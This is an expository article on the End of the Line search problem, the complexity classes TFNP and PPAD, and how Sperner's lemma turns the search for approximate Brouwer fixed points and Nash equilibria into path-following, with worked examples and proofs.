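# The End of the Line problem and the complexity of finding fixed points

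## Why does NP-completeness not fit problems that always have a solution?

End of the Line is a search problem in computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how long a computer needs to solve them. The input describes a huge network of one-way paths and loops and names one place where a path begins. The task is to find another place where a path begins or ends. Such a place always exists, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. The problem matters mainly because it is as hard as two older problems, finding a point that a continuous function barely moves and finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. In all three cases, a theorem guarantees that a solution exists. Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but that almost certainly can't be done for these problems because they always have a solution.

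### Fast algorithms and short descriptions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as n³ steps for an input of n bits. Complexity theorists define "fast" as running in polynomial time. Trying every string of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial. Even at n = 100, n³ is only a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

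The size of an input is the length of its description, and a short description can specify a huge object. The description is usually a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, illustrates this with a maze on a grid of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ points. Nobody could draw that maze for n = 100, but a modest circuit can describe it. The input bits give the location of a possible wall, and the single output bit is 1 if the wall is there. Suppose the maze has one entrance, and the task is to find a dead end or a fork. One must exist, because without forks the entrance leads into a single corridor, which has to stop somewhere. Checking that a given spot is a dead end takes a few runs of the circuit, but searching the grid point by point takes time exponential in n.

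Theorists prefer to describe the maze with a circuit rather than an ordinary computer program because evaluating a circuit takes time polynomial in the length of its description, whereas a program's length gives no clear bound on how long it will run (Hollender, 2021, *Structural Results for Total Search Complexity Classes*).

### Search problems and reductions

The best-known classes in complexity theory contain yes/no problems. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula in true/false variables has an assignment of values that makes it true. P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is an assignment that makes the formula true.

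In a search problem, the task is to find a certificate. Formally, the problem is a relation R between instances x and solutions y. Given x, an algorithm must produce some y with (x, y) in R, or answer "no" if there is none. It is an NP search problem if solutions are at most polynomially longer than instances and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether (x, y) belongs to R. P = NP holds exactly when every NP search problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so moving from decision to search does not change the central question of the field.

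Theorists compare search problems using reductions. A reduction from X to Y is a pair of polynomial-time maps, f and g. The map f turns each instance x of X into an instance f(x) of Y, and g turns every solution y of f(x) into a solution g(x, y) of x. A fast algorithm for Y therefore gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. SAT and thousands of other problems are complete for NP, which is why a proof of NP-completeness counts as strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

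### The theorems of Brouwer and Nash

Let f be a continuous function from the cube [0,1]ᵈ to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, f has a fixed point, which is a point x with f(x) = x. The same holds for a ball or a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron and their analogues in higher dimensions). In one dimension, the theorem holds because the graph of f is a continuous curve from the left side of the unit square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal. The theorem fails on the entire real line, where the shift x ↦ x + 1 is continuous but has no fixed point.

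A computer cannot always write down a fixed point. The function f(x) = 1 − x² maps [0,1] to itself, and its only fixed point in that interval is (√5 − 1)/2, which is irrational. The usual remedy is to ask for an approximate solution, as *The Hairy Ball Problem is PPAD-Complete* (Goldberg and Hollender, 2019) does for a related theorem. For Brouwer's theorem, that means a point that f moves by at most a stated ε. In this example, x = 0.618 works for ε = 0.0001, since f moves it by less than 0.00008.

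Nash's theorem concerns games with finitely many players, each of whom has finitely many actions. Goldberg's survey includes the stag hunt, in which two hunters choose independently between stag and hare. A stag takes both of them to catch, while either can catch a hare alone. With Goldberg's payoffs divided by 8, so that they lie between 0 and 1, the game looks like this (Alice's payoff first):

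| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice hunts stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 1/8 |
| **Alice hunts hare** | 1/8, 0 | 1/8, 1/8 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If Bob hunts stag with probability q, Alice's expected payoff is q from hunting stag and 1/8 from hunting hare. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixed strategies, one for each player, from which no player can raise their own expected payoff by deviating alone. The stag hunt has three equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 1/8. In the third, both actions give the same expected payoff, so neither player gains by changing strategy. Other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have an equilibrium only if the players randomise.

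In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Suppose each hunter goes for the stag with probability 1/16. Each hunter's expected payoff is then 1/16 × 1/16 + 15/16 × 1/8 = 31/256, while the best alternative, always hunting hare, gives 32/256. This pair of strategies is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1/256, although it is halfway between two exact equilibria.

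Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof directly from Brouwer's theorem. That paper also describes a small three-player poker game with exactly one equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. Exact equilibria of three-player games can therefore be irrational, as fixed points can. If the payoffs of a two-player game are fractions, however, at least one equilibrium consists of fractions that are short to write down.

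### Problems where the answer is never "no"

A search problem is total if every instance has at least one solution. *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity* (Megiddo and Papadimitriou, 1991) introduced TFNP, short for "total functions in NP", as the class of total NP search problems. TFNP includes finding an equilibrium of a two-player game and finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point. It also includes factoring whole numbers, since number theory guarantees that a factorization exists.

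A problem is in TFNP only if every input has a solution and proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Every list of cities has a shortest tour, but nobody knows a fast way to check that a proposed tour is the shortest, and finding it is NP-hard. Hollender gives a subtler example, in which the task is to find a satisfying assignment for a formula that is promised to be satisfiable. Assignments are easy to check, but a solution is guaranteed only by the promise, which no known fast algorithm can verify. This problem is also NP-hard.

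If one of these problems were NP-hard, NP and coNP would be the same class, which would be surprising. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate. A satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every unsatisfiable formula. If one existed, NP would equal coNP.

Suppose that SAT reduces to the problem of finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. Farina, in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)*, points out that this fails trivially under the strict definition, because an unsatisfiable formula has no solution for the backward map g to return. We can instead let g return "no" in that case. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), describe the resulting reduction as two algorithms. A₁ turns a formula φ into a game A₁(φ). A₂ turns any equilibrium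 of that game into a satisfying assignment of φ if one exists, and into "no" otherwise.

1. Take an unsatisfiable formula φ. The game A₁(φ) still has an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem, and it has one with a short description.
2. Offer that equilibrium as a certificate that φ is unsatisfiable. To check it, a verifier computes A₁(φ) and confirms that the strategies are an equilibrium of that game. It then runs A₂ on them and confirms that the output is "no". Both checks take polynomial time.
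3. No satisfiable formula can pass. If φ had a satisfying assignment, A₂ would turn every equilibrium of A₁(φ) into such an assignment and would never output "no".
4. Every unsatisfiable formula therefore has a short certificate, and no other formula has one. Since every problem in coNP reduces to unsatisfiability, NP = coNP.

The argument uses only one fact about games, that a short, checkable solution always exists, so it covers every problem in TFNP. The argument also covers looser reductions, which may call a solver for the total problem many times, because the certificate can list the answers to all the calls.

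The conclusion depends on NP and coNP being different, which nobody has proved, though Goldberg reports that complexity theorists consider NP = coNP almost as unlikely as P = NP. The argument gives no reason to think that equilibria are easy to find. It shows only that NP-hardness is the wrong measure of the difficulty. A small change to the problem confirms that totality is the obstacle. If the equilibrium must also give a player at least a certain payoff, a solution may not exist, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

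### Why TFNP itself seems to have no hardest problem

The natural alternative to NP-completeness is to show that finding an equilibrium is complete for TFNP, and so as hard as any total problem can be, but nobody knows a complete problem for TFNP.

A complete problem for NP is easy to construct. The input is a description of a checking algorithm, a time limit and an instance, and the task is to find a string that the algorithm accepts within the limit. Every NP search problem is a special case of this one. The same construction for TFNP would have to admit only checking algorithms that accept some solution for every instance. Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs*, observed that this property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can tell from an algorithm's description whether it holds. If the construction admits every algorithm,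 some inputs have no solution and the problem falls outside TFNP. Papadimitriou called classes like TFNP "semantic", since membership depends on how an algorithm behaves on all inputs, and called a class "syntactic" if the form of the description settles membership.

Megiddo and Papadimitriou raised the conjecture that TFNP has no complete problem, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Pudlák argues that each total problem rests on some mathematical principle that ensures a solution, and that a single principle behind all of them seems unlikely. He also concedes that belief in a conjecture of this sort comes down to subjective feeling. *Complete Disjoint coNP-Pairs but no Complete Total Polynomial Search Problems* (2019) gives more technical support. It constructs an oracle, a black box that instantly answers queries from any algorithm,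 and shows that TFNP has no complete problem when algorithms can use it. Many standard arguments remain valid when such an oracle is available, so they cannot prove that a complete problem exists. Proving the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every problem in TFNP has a fast algorithm and any of them is trivially complete.

*New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain* (2019) also gives a version of the question about proofs. TFNP has a complete problem exactly when there is a single formal theory, with fixed axioms, such that every problem in TFNP reduces to a problem that the theory proves total. If such a theory exists and is sound, we can construct a complete problem by requiring each input to include a proof in the theory that its checking algorithm always has a solution. This removes the obstacle because a computer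 can check a proof, even though it cannot decide totality.

In 1994, Papadimitriou proposed grouping total problems by the lemma used to prove that their solutions exist. This is possible because every natural total problem comes with an existence proof, and many of these proofs share a style. The lemma is often very simple. In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *How hard is it to solve a problem*, Papadimitriou described following existence proofs through pages of difficult mathematics, all of which translates into fast algorithms, until one step does not. That step is "sometimes mathematically the easiest step, a trivial combinatorial argument."

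One lemma that guarantees a solution is that every finite graph has an even number of vertices with an odd number of edges. Anyone who knows one odd vertex can be sure that there is another, but in a graph with 2ⁿ vertices the lemma does not show where it is. A complexity class can be built on this kind of lemma by using circuits to describe the graph, with a rule for reading them that ensures any circuits yield a graph satisfying the lemma's conditions. The search problem then always has a solution, without any promise about the input. The class consists of all problems that reduce to this search problem, which is therefore complete for the class. The proofs of Brouwer's and Nash's theorems lead to the directed form of the lemma, for graphs in which each vertex has at most one edge in and one edge out. The search problem for this form is End of the Line, and the resulting class is PPAD.

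## What exactly does End of the Line ask?

The input to End of the Line is a pair of Boolean circuits, S and P, each of which turns a string of n bits into another string of n bits. The 2ⁿ strings are the vertices of a directed graph. S stands for "successor" and P for "predecessor": S(v) is the vertex that should come after v, and P(v) is the vertex that should come before it. A circuit always produces some output, so a vertex with no successor points to itself, with S(v) = v, and a vertex with no predecessor has P(v) = v. Write 0 for the string of n zeros. Every input must satisfy P(0) = 0 ≠ S(0), which gives 0 a successor but no predecessor. The task is to find a vertex v that passes at least one of two tests:

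- P(S(v)) ≠ v
- v ≠ 0 and S(P(v)) ≠ v

A vertex passes the first test if stepping forward and then back does not return to it. This happens at a sink, which has a predecessor but no successor. A vertex passes the second test if stepping back and then forward does not return to it. This happens at a source, which has a successor but no predecessor. The second test excludes 0 because 0 is already given as a source in the input.

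### How two circuits describe a graph

An edge runs from v to a different vertex w only if S(v) = w and P(w) = v. Each vertex v therefore has at most one outgoing edge, to S(v), and at most one incoming edge, from P(v). Whatever S and P compute, the graph consists of separate lines, cycles and isolated vertices.

Take n = 3, with the lines 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and 001 → 100, and with 010 and 111 isolated. The circuits then have these values:

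| v | S(v) | P(v) | P(S(v)) | S(P(v)) | Role of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 | 000 | 101 | the given source |
| 001 | 100 | 001 | 001 | 100 | source: **solution** |
| 010 | 010 | 010 | 010 | 010 | isolated |
| 011 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 011 | inside a line |
| 100 | 100 | 001 | 001 | 100 | sink: **solution** |
| 101 | 011 | 000 | 101 | 101 | inside a line |
| 110 | 110 | 011 | 011 | 110 | sink: **solution** |
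| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | isolated |

The vertices 110 and 100 pass the first test and 001 passes the second, so there are three solutions. The isolated vertices pass neither test. If 010 and 111 pointed to each other instead, they would form a cycle, which would add no solutions because every vertex on a cycle has an edge in and an edge out.

Changing just one value, P(110), to 111 removes the edge from 011 to 110, because S still gives 110 as the successor of 011 but P no longer gives 011 as the predecessor of 110. The line from 000 now stops at 011, which is a solution because P(S(011)) = 111. The vertex 110 no longer has any edges, but it remains a solution because P(S(110)) = 111. For this reason, *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) describes the task as finding "another endpoint or a local inconsistency".

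Inconsistencies have to count as solutions because nobody could check in a reasonable time that S and P agree at all 2ⁿ vertices. If the definition required agreement, it would have to rely on a promise that the circuits agree. The actual definition only sets a condition on the vertex 0, which we can check by running each circuit once on 0.

A simple repair removes the inconsistencies, so they do not make the problem easier in any important way. Let S′(v) = S(v) if P(S(v)) = v, and let S′(v) = v otherwise. Define P′ the same way, with S and P exchanged. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) uses the same local checks to decide whether a vertex has an edge out or an edge in. The circuits for S′ and P′ always agree with each other and are only slightly larger than the originals. The solutions of the repaired instance are exactly the endpoints other than 0, and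 each of them also solves the original instance. The repair fails only if P(S(0)) ≠ 0, because 0 then loses its edge. In that case, 0 itself passes the first test, so the search is over.

### Why a solution always exists

Suppose that the circuits agree and that 0 really is a source. Start at 0 and keep moving to the successor.

1. The walk never returns to 0, because 0 has no edge in.
2. The walk never returns to any other vertex. Suppose w were the first vertex that it reached twice. The vertices just before w on the two visits would have to be different, since otherwise the walk would have repeated a vertex before it repeated w. So w would have two edges in, which is impossible.
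3. There are only 2ⁿ vertices, so the walk must stop after at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. It stops at a vertex with an edge in and no edge out, which is a sink.

In fact, the number of endpoints other than 0 is always odd; the example above has three. Every line has one source and one sink, so the total number of endpoints, including 0, is even.

Checking a proposed solution v takes only four runs of the circuits, to compute S(v), P(S(v)), P(v) and S(P(v)). End of the Line is therefore in TFNP.

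### How long the walk can be

The existence proof is also an algorithm, but it can be extremely slow. Suppose S adds 1 to v, read as a binary number, and P subtracts 1, except that S leaves the largest number unchanged and P leaves 0 unchanged. Circuits for this need only a few gates per bit, but they describe a single line through all 2ⁿ vertices, so the walk to the other end is exponentially long in the size of the input. For n = 100, it takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

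There is no need to walk along this particular line, because the vertex reached after k steps is obviously k. But circuits can also join the strings in an order with no visible pattern, and there is no known way to work out quickly where such a walk will be after k steps. Testing the strings one at a time is no better in the worst case, since there may be only one solution among 2ⁿ strings. Goldberg writes that the graph permits "efficient local exploration", while its non-local properties are opaque. The neighbours of any vertex are easy to find, but you can't tell from them how far away the end is or which part of the graph to search.

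### The class PPAD

PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce to End of the Line. The name is short for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs", after the counting argument above. A problem is PPAD-hard if End of the Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. To show that a problem belongs to PPAD, one translates its instances into graphs made of lines. To show that it is PPAD-hard, one builds an instance of the problem that encodes an arbitrary pair of circuits S and P.

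Papadimitriou originally defined PPAD with a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, instead of circuits. Given an instance x and a string c, the machine outputs two strings, the candidate predecessor and successor of c. As in the circuit version, there is an edge from c to d only if d is the candidate successor of c and c is the candidate predecessor of d. The two versions define the same class because a polynomial-time computation on inputs of a fixed length can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. The circuit version is more common today, and Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2018) describe reducibility to End of the Line as the most commonly used definition of PPAD.

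PPAD contains every total search problem that has a fast algorithm, since the reduction can solve such a problem directly. A proof that End of the Line has no fast algorithm would prove that P ≠ NP, since every problem in TFNP would have a fast algorithm if P = NP.

PPAD would not grow if we allowed looser reductions, which can call a solver for End of the Line many times. Hollender notes that Buss and Johnson proved PPAD is closed under these reductions, so a single call on a well-chosen instance can replace the many calls.

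### The end of this particular line

The existence proof leads to one specific solution, the sink of the line that starts at 0, but any solution to End of the Line is acceptable. In the 3-bit example, the line from 000 ends at 110, and 100 and 001 are also correct answers. Goldberg considers "End of Line" arguably the better name, since there may be many lines and the solution need not lie on any specific one.

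The problem becomes much harder if the answer must be the other end of the line that starts at the given source. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, call this stricter problem Other End of This Line. It always has a solution, but there is no obvious short way to prove that a given answer is correct. A few runs of the circuits are enough to check that 110 and 100 are both sinks, but not to determine which one is on the line from 000.

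Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long the computation takes. A search problem is PSPACE-complete if it can be solved with polynomial memory and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. PSPACE contains NP, because an algorithm can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory, and it contains coNP for the same reason. Complexity theorists generally expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

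Polynomial memory is certainly enough to find the other end of the line, since a walk has to store only the current vertex. For the converse, the idea is to make the line a record of a computation:

1. Take any algorithm that uses polynomial memory. Its configuration at a given moment, meaning the contents of its memory and its place in the program, is a string of polynomial length. A small circuit can compute the next configuration, and this circuit will serve as S.
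2. P has to compute the previous configuration, but there may be several. If the algorithm sets a bit to 0, the result is the same whether the bit was 0 or 1 before.
3. Replace the algorithm with a reversible one, in which every configuration has at most one predecessor. Charles Bennett showed that this is possible without using more than polynomial memory.
4. Relabel the configurations so that the starting one is 0. The line from 0 is now the history of the computation, and at its end is the halted configuration, which contains the answer.

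The third step is the difficult one. *The Complexity of Iterated Reversible Computation* (Eppstein, 2023) explains that the usual way to make logic reversible leaves "garbage" bits behind, and over exponentially many steps these can take up more than polynomial memory. Bennett's method saves a small number of checkpoints instead. To advance 2ᵏ steps from a saved configuration, the machine first computes the halfway configuration and uses it to compute the final one. It then repeats the first half in reverse to clear the halfway configuration from memory. The machine handles each half in the same way, so it never needs more than about k checkpoints at once. The computation takes more steps, which only makes the line longer.

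The same construction shows why finding any other endpoint is a weaker requirement than finding the end of the given line. It is easy to write down a halted configuration that contains the answer "yes". If it has a predecessor, it is the end of some line and therefore solves End of the Line. But that line may start at a configuration unrelated to the real input, in which case the answer is useless. If the correct end always had a short certificate, so would the answer to every problem in PSPACE, and NP would equal PSPACE.

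### What this means for path-following algorithms

Many algorithms for finding fixed points and equilibria follow a line of this kind. In *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions*, Goldberg (2015) defines path-following algorithms generally as those that translate their input into an instance of End of the Line, walk from 0 to the sink, and translate the sink back into a solution. These algorithms take exponential time in the worst case but need only polynomial memory.

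Homotopy methods are an important example. They start with a function F₀ that has one obvious fixed point and deform it into the function of interest, F₁, using the mixtures (1 − t)F₀ + tF₁ as t goes from 0 to 1. The fixed point moves as the function changes, and the algorithm tracks it. The path can double back, so that t has to decrease for a while before it can increase again. Goldberg and colleagues constructed cases in which this happens exponentially many times. They also proved that finding the fixed point that such a method reaches is PSPACE-complete. The same holds for the equilibrium selected by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's tracing procedure, a theory of which equilibrium players will settle on, and for the equilibria found by the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classical method for two-player games.

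These results are stronger than a proof that the algorithms are slow, because they imply that no other method can quickly compute the same outputs unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast algorithm. A fast algorithm might still find a different fixed point or equilibrium.

An algorithm can take exponential time without its output being this hard to compute. One example tests strings in numerical order and returns the first solution it finds. It also needs exponential time and little memory, but if someone claims that it returns a different solution, an earlier solution is a short proof of the error. There is no comparable proof that a sink lies on the wrong line. Goldberg conjectured that computing the output of any path-following algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem is PSPACE-complete, which was true of all such algorithms known in 2015.

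The two-dimensional case was a good test of the conjecture because the usual proof of PPAD-hardness does not carry over. Lines drawn in a plane sometimes have to cross. The standard remedy, due to Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, is to let the two lines swap their onward portions at the crossing. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* points out that this preserves the sources and sinks but changes which source leads to which sink. Preserving the sources and sinks is enough for End of the Line, but the swap destroys the information about where the line from 0 ends. Goldberg instead proved PSPACE-completeness with a layout of paths that evaluates a logical formula containing "for all" and "there exists". The path from the known starting point leads to one exit if the formula is true and to another if it is false.

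### What if several sources are known?

Suppose the input names two sources instead of one, and the task is to find any sink or any third source. This problem is at least as hard as the original, even though there must now be at least two sinks, because two copies of an ordinary instance, side by side, form an instance with two known sources. The question is whether it is harder. We can't solve it just by giving the graph to an End of the Line solver and naming only one of the sources, because the solver may return the other one.

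Hollender and Goldberg (2018), in *The Complexity of Multi-source Variants of the End-of-Line Problem*, proved that the two problems are equivalent. Their reduction builds a new graph whose vertices are, roughly, pairs of vertices of the old one. It helps to imagine two tokens, one on each known source, that move by these rules:

1. If neither token is on a sink, both move one step forward.
2. If one token is on a sink and the other is inside a line, the second waits while the first goes back, step by step, to the start of its line. Both then move forward again.
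3. If both tokens are on sinks, they stop.

In the 3-bit example, let 000 and 001 both be known. The tokens move from (000, 001) to (101, 100). The second token is on a sink, so it returns to 001, giving (101, 001). The next forward move gives (011, 100), and the second token returns to 001 again. From (011, 001) the tokens move to (110, 100). Both are now on sinks, and either sink solves the original problem.

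In the obvious construction, the tokens only move forward, so a position with one token on the known source 000 and the other inside a line, such as (000, 011), would have no predecessor. It would be a source of the new graph, and so a permissible answer, but it would contain no new endpoint of the old graph. The second rule gives every such position a predecessor. It also means that a position with just one token on a sink is no longer an endpoint, although it would have been a useful answer. Hollender and Goldberg describe this as "sacrificing" some sinks to eliminate bad sources.

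Each position also records whether a token is on its way back, so every move can be undone and small circuits can compute both the next position and the previous one. The only sources in the new graph are pairs of old sources, and the only sinks are pairs of old sinks. Only one of these pairs, the starting position, consists entirely of known endpoints, so any other endpoint a solver returns must contain a previously unknown source or sink of the old graph. With k known sources, the construction uses k tokens and needs at most kn + k² bits to describe a position, so it still works if k grows polynomially with the size of the input.

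Several other variants are equivalent to End of the Line. If the input names k sources and a smaller number m of sinks, one can add an edge from each known sink to a different known source, which leaves k − m known sources and no known sinks. If there are more known sinks than sources, one first reverses every edge. If the numbers are equal, no other endpoint need exist. Hollender and Goldberg also considered a more demanding variant, in which one is given k sources and must find either k sinks or k new sources. This too reduces to a single instance of End of the Line. The problem appears to become harder only when the answer must include a sink.

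The result about several sources also filled a gap in an older proof. A vertex in a directed graph is unbalanced if it has different numbers of edges in and out. If a graph has one unbalanced vertex, it must have another, and Beame and colleagues had stated in 1998 that finding another is equivalent to End of the Line. The natural reduction splits each vertex into copies. The first copy gets the first edge in and the first edge out, the second copy gets the second edge in and the second edge out, and so on. A vertex with two edges in and five edges out becomes two ordinary vertices and three sources. The original argument worked only if the known vertex had an imbalance of exactly 1, since otherwise the new graph has several known sources. Hollender and Goldberg's theorem makes the reduction work for any imbalance. Hollender also used the theorem to show that PPAD contains the hairy ball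 problem, which is to find a point where a continuous field of arrows along the surface of a sphere almost vanishes.

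## How does the search for a fixed point become a walk along a line?

To show that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is in PPAD, we turn a continuous function f into a graph of lines. Every endpoint except the known one is a place that f barely moves. The standard method covers the function's domain with a fine grid and colours each grid point by the direction f moves it. A walk then goes from cell to cell until it reaches one whose corners have all the colours. The walk depends only on the colours, so we can study it first without f.

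### Sperner's lemma

Take a triangle whose corners have the colours 0, 1 and 2, and cut it into small triangles that meet only at corners or along whole sides. Give each remaining corner of the small triangles one of the three colours. Corners inside the big triangle can have any of these colours, but a corner on one of its sides must have the colour of one of that side's two ends. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the number of small triangles with all three colours is then odd, so there is at least one.

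Here is an example with nine small triangles, labelled A to I:

```
         2
        / \
       / A \
      0-----1
     / \ C / \
    / B \ / D \
   2-----0-----2
  / \ F / \ H / \
 / E \ / G \ / I \
0-----0-----1-----1
```

The triangles A, D and H have all three colours. The number of such triangles must be odd, and a picture from *Rental Harmony* (Su, 1999), a paper on how housemates can divide the rent, helps show why. The big triangle is a house and the small triangles are its rooms. A side of a room is a door if one end has colour 0 and the other has colour 1. The example has four doors: one in the bottom wall of G, one between G and H, one between D and C, and one between C and A.

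1. No room has more than two doors. A room with a door has a corner of colour 0 and a corner of colour 1. If the third corner has colour 2, there is no other door. If the third corner has colour 0 or 1, there is exactly one other door. A room therefore has exactly one door if it has all three colours, and otherwise it has two or none.
2. The house has an odd number of outer doors. They are all on the bottom side, because the left side has no points of colour 1 and the right side has none of colour 0. The bottom side starts with 0 and ends with 1, so the colour changes an odd number of times along it.
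3. Enter through an outer door and keep going, always leaving a room by the door you have not just used. You can't come back to an earlier room, because it would need a third door. The walk must therefore end, either in a room with only one door or back outside the house.
4. Walks that end outside use up the outer doors in pairs. Since the number of outer doors is odd, an odd number of walks must end in three-coloured rooms. Any other three-coloured rooms are the two ends of walks that never go outside, so they also come in pairs.

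In the example, the walk from outside enters G and stops in H. A separate walk links D to A through C.

Su traces this walking proof to Cohen and Kuhn. A faster proof adds up the number of doors in every room. Each inner door counts twice and each outer door once, so the total is odd, and so is the number of rooms with exactly one door. But unlike the walk, this argument doesn't show how to find a three-coloured room.

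### Making the walk an instance of End of the Line

Let the small triangles be the vertices of a graph, with an edge between any two that share a door. The graph consists of lines, cycles and isolated vertices. We still need a direction for each edge, a single known source, and circuits for S and P.

The walk always goes through a door with colour 0 on its left and colour 1 on its right. To check that this is consistent, we can list the colours of a triangle's corners anticlockwise. The walk enters through a side coloured 0 then 1 and leaves through a side coloured 1 then 0, so a triangle with two doors has one entrance and one exit. The order of the colours on a shared side is reversed in the neighbouring triangle, so an exit from one is always an entrance to the other. A triangle coloured 0, 1, 2 has an entrance but no exit, so it is a sink, while a triangle coloured 0, 2, 1 is a source.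 The edges in the example are G → H and D → C → A, so H and A are sinks and D is a source.

Tucker's lemma, a relative of Sperner's lemma, also has a path-following proof, but *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) points out that the edges in that proof have no natural direction. The corresponding search problem is not known to be in PPAD.

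The bottom side can also cause problems. If its colours are 0, 1, 0, 1, it has two entrances and an exit, so a walk has more than one place to start and can leave the house without finding a solution. Papadimitriou fixed this by adding a fan of long, thin triangles below the bottom side, which join its corner of colour 0 to the other points along it. None of the new triangles has a corner of colour 2, so they add no solutions. The only outer door left is the long edge that joins the two bottom corners of the house. The outermost triangle of the fan is the known source. In the example, the walk passes through two of these long triangles before it reaches G.

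For a hard instance, each side has 2ᵐ segments, and a circuit computes the colour of any point from its coordinates. About 2m + 1 bits are enough to specify a small triangle's position and whether it points up or down. S runs the colouring circuit on the triangle's three corners, looks for a side coloured 1 then 0, and returns the triangle across that side, or the same triangle if there is no such side. P does the same with a side coloured 0 then 1. Strings that don't correspond to a triangle become isolated vertices, and the known source is relabelled 0.

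A colouring circuit might break the rule on the sides of the big triangle, which have too many points to check. *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, Chen and Azar's notes from a course taught by Constantinos Daskalakis, describes two remedies. We can accept a wrongly coloured boundary point as a solution, or we can ignore the circuit on the boundary and use a fixed legal colouring there.

The problem of finding a three-coloured triangle is therefore in PPAD. A solver may return D or A instead of H, although the walk from outside never reaches D or A. Chen and Deng (2006) proved in *On the Complexity of 2D Discrete Fixed Point Problem* that the problem is also PPAD-hard.

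### From a function to colours

Let f be a continuous function from the unit square to itself. We divide the square into a grid of small squares of side h, and cut each of these into two triangles along the diagonal from its bottom left corner to its top right corner. The unit square then serves as the big triangle in Sperner's lemma, with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Its third side bends at (1,1), but the proof of the lemma does not rely on the sides being straight.

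Colour each grid point x = (x₁, x₂) by these rules:

- If x₁ > 0 and f does not increase the first coordinate, x has colour 1.
- Otherwise, if x₂ > 0 and f does not increase the second coordinate, x has colour 2.
- Otherwise, x has colour 0. In this case, f decreases neither coordinate.

These colours obey Sperner's rule because f maps the square into itself. Colour 1 cannot appear on the left side, where x₁ = 0, and colour 2 cannot appear on the bottom. On the right side and the top, one coordinate is already 1, so f cannot increase it and the point does not have colour 0.

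The function f moves the corners of a three-coloured triangle in conflicting directions. A continuous function can change direction this sharply over a very short distance only if it barely moves the points there, so the points of a small three-coloured triangle should be nearly fixed.

For example, let f turn the square anticlockwise by 90 degrees about its centre, so that f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₂, x₁). With h = 1/3, the 16 grid points have these colours:

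```
2   1   1   1
2   1   1   1
2   2   1   1
0   0   0   1
```

The only outer door is between the last two points of the bottom row. The walk enters there, passes through three triangles that meet at (2/3, 0), and stops in a fourth, with corners (1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3). This is the only triangle with all three colours. It doesn't contain the only fixed point of f, the centre of the square, and because the grid is so coarse, f still moves the triangle's corners a long way.

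### How fine the grid must be

We need a limit on how fast f can vary. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y, so it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. Here |x − y| is the largest difference between x and y in any one coordinate. The grid has mesh h, so two points in the same small triangle are at most h apart.

Let g(x) = f(x) − x, the displacement of x. If x and y are in the same small triangle, each coordinate of f(x) differs from that of f(y) by at most Lh, and each coordinate of x differs from that of y by at most h. Each coordinate of g therefore changes by at most (L + 1)h within the triangle.

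Now suppose that the triangle has all three colours. Let z₀, z₁ and z₂ be its corners of colours 0, 1 and 2, and let x be any point in it. For i = 1 and i = 2:

- At z₀, f does not decrease coordinate i, so gᵢ(z₀) ≥ 0 and therefore gᵢ(x) ≥ −(L + 1)h.
- At zᵢ, f does not increase coordinate i, so gᵢ(zᵢ) ≤ 0 and therefore gᵢ(x) ≤ (L + 1)h.

So f moves every point of a three-coloured triangle by at most **(L + 1)h**. The rotation has L = 1, so the bound is 2/3 when h = 1/3. The rotation moves the corner (1/3, 0) to (1, 1/3), a distance of 2/3, so the bound cannot be improved in this case.

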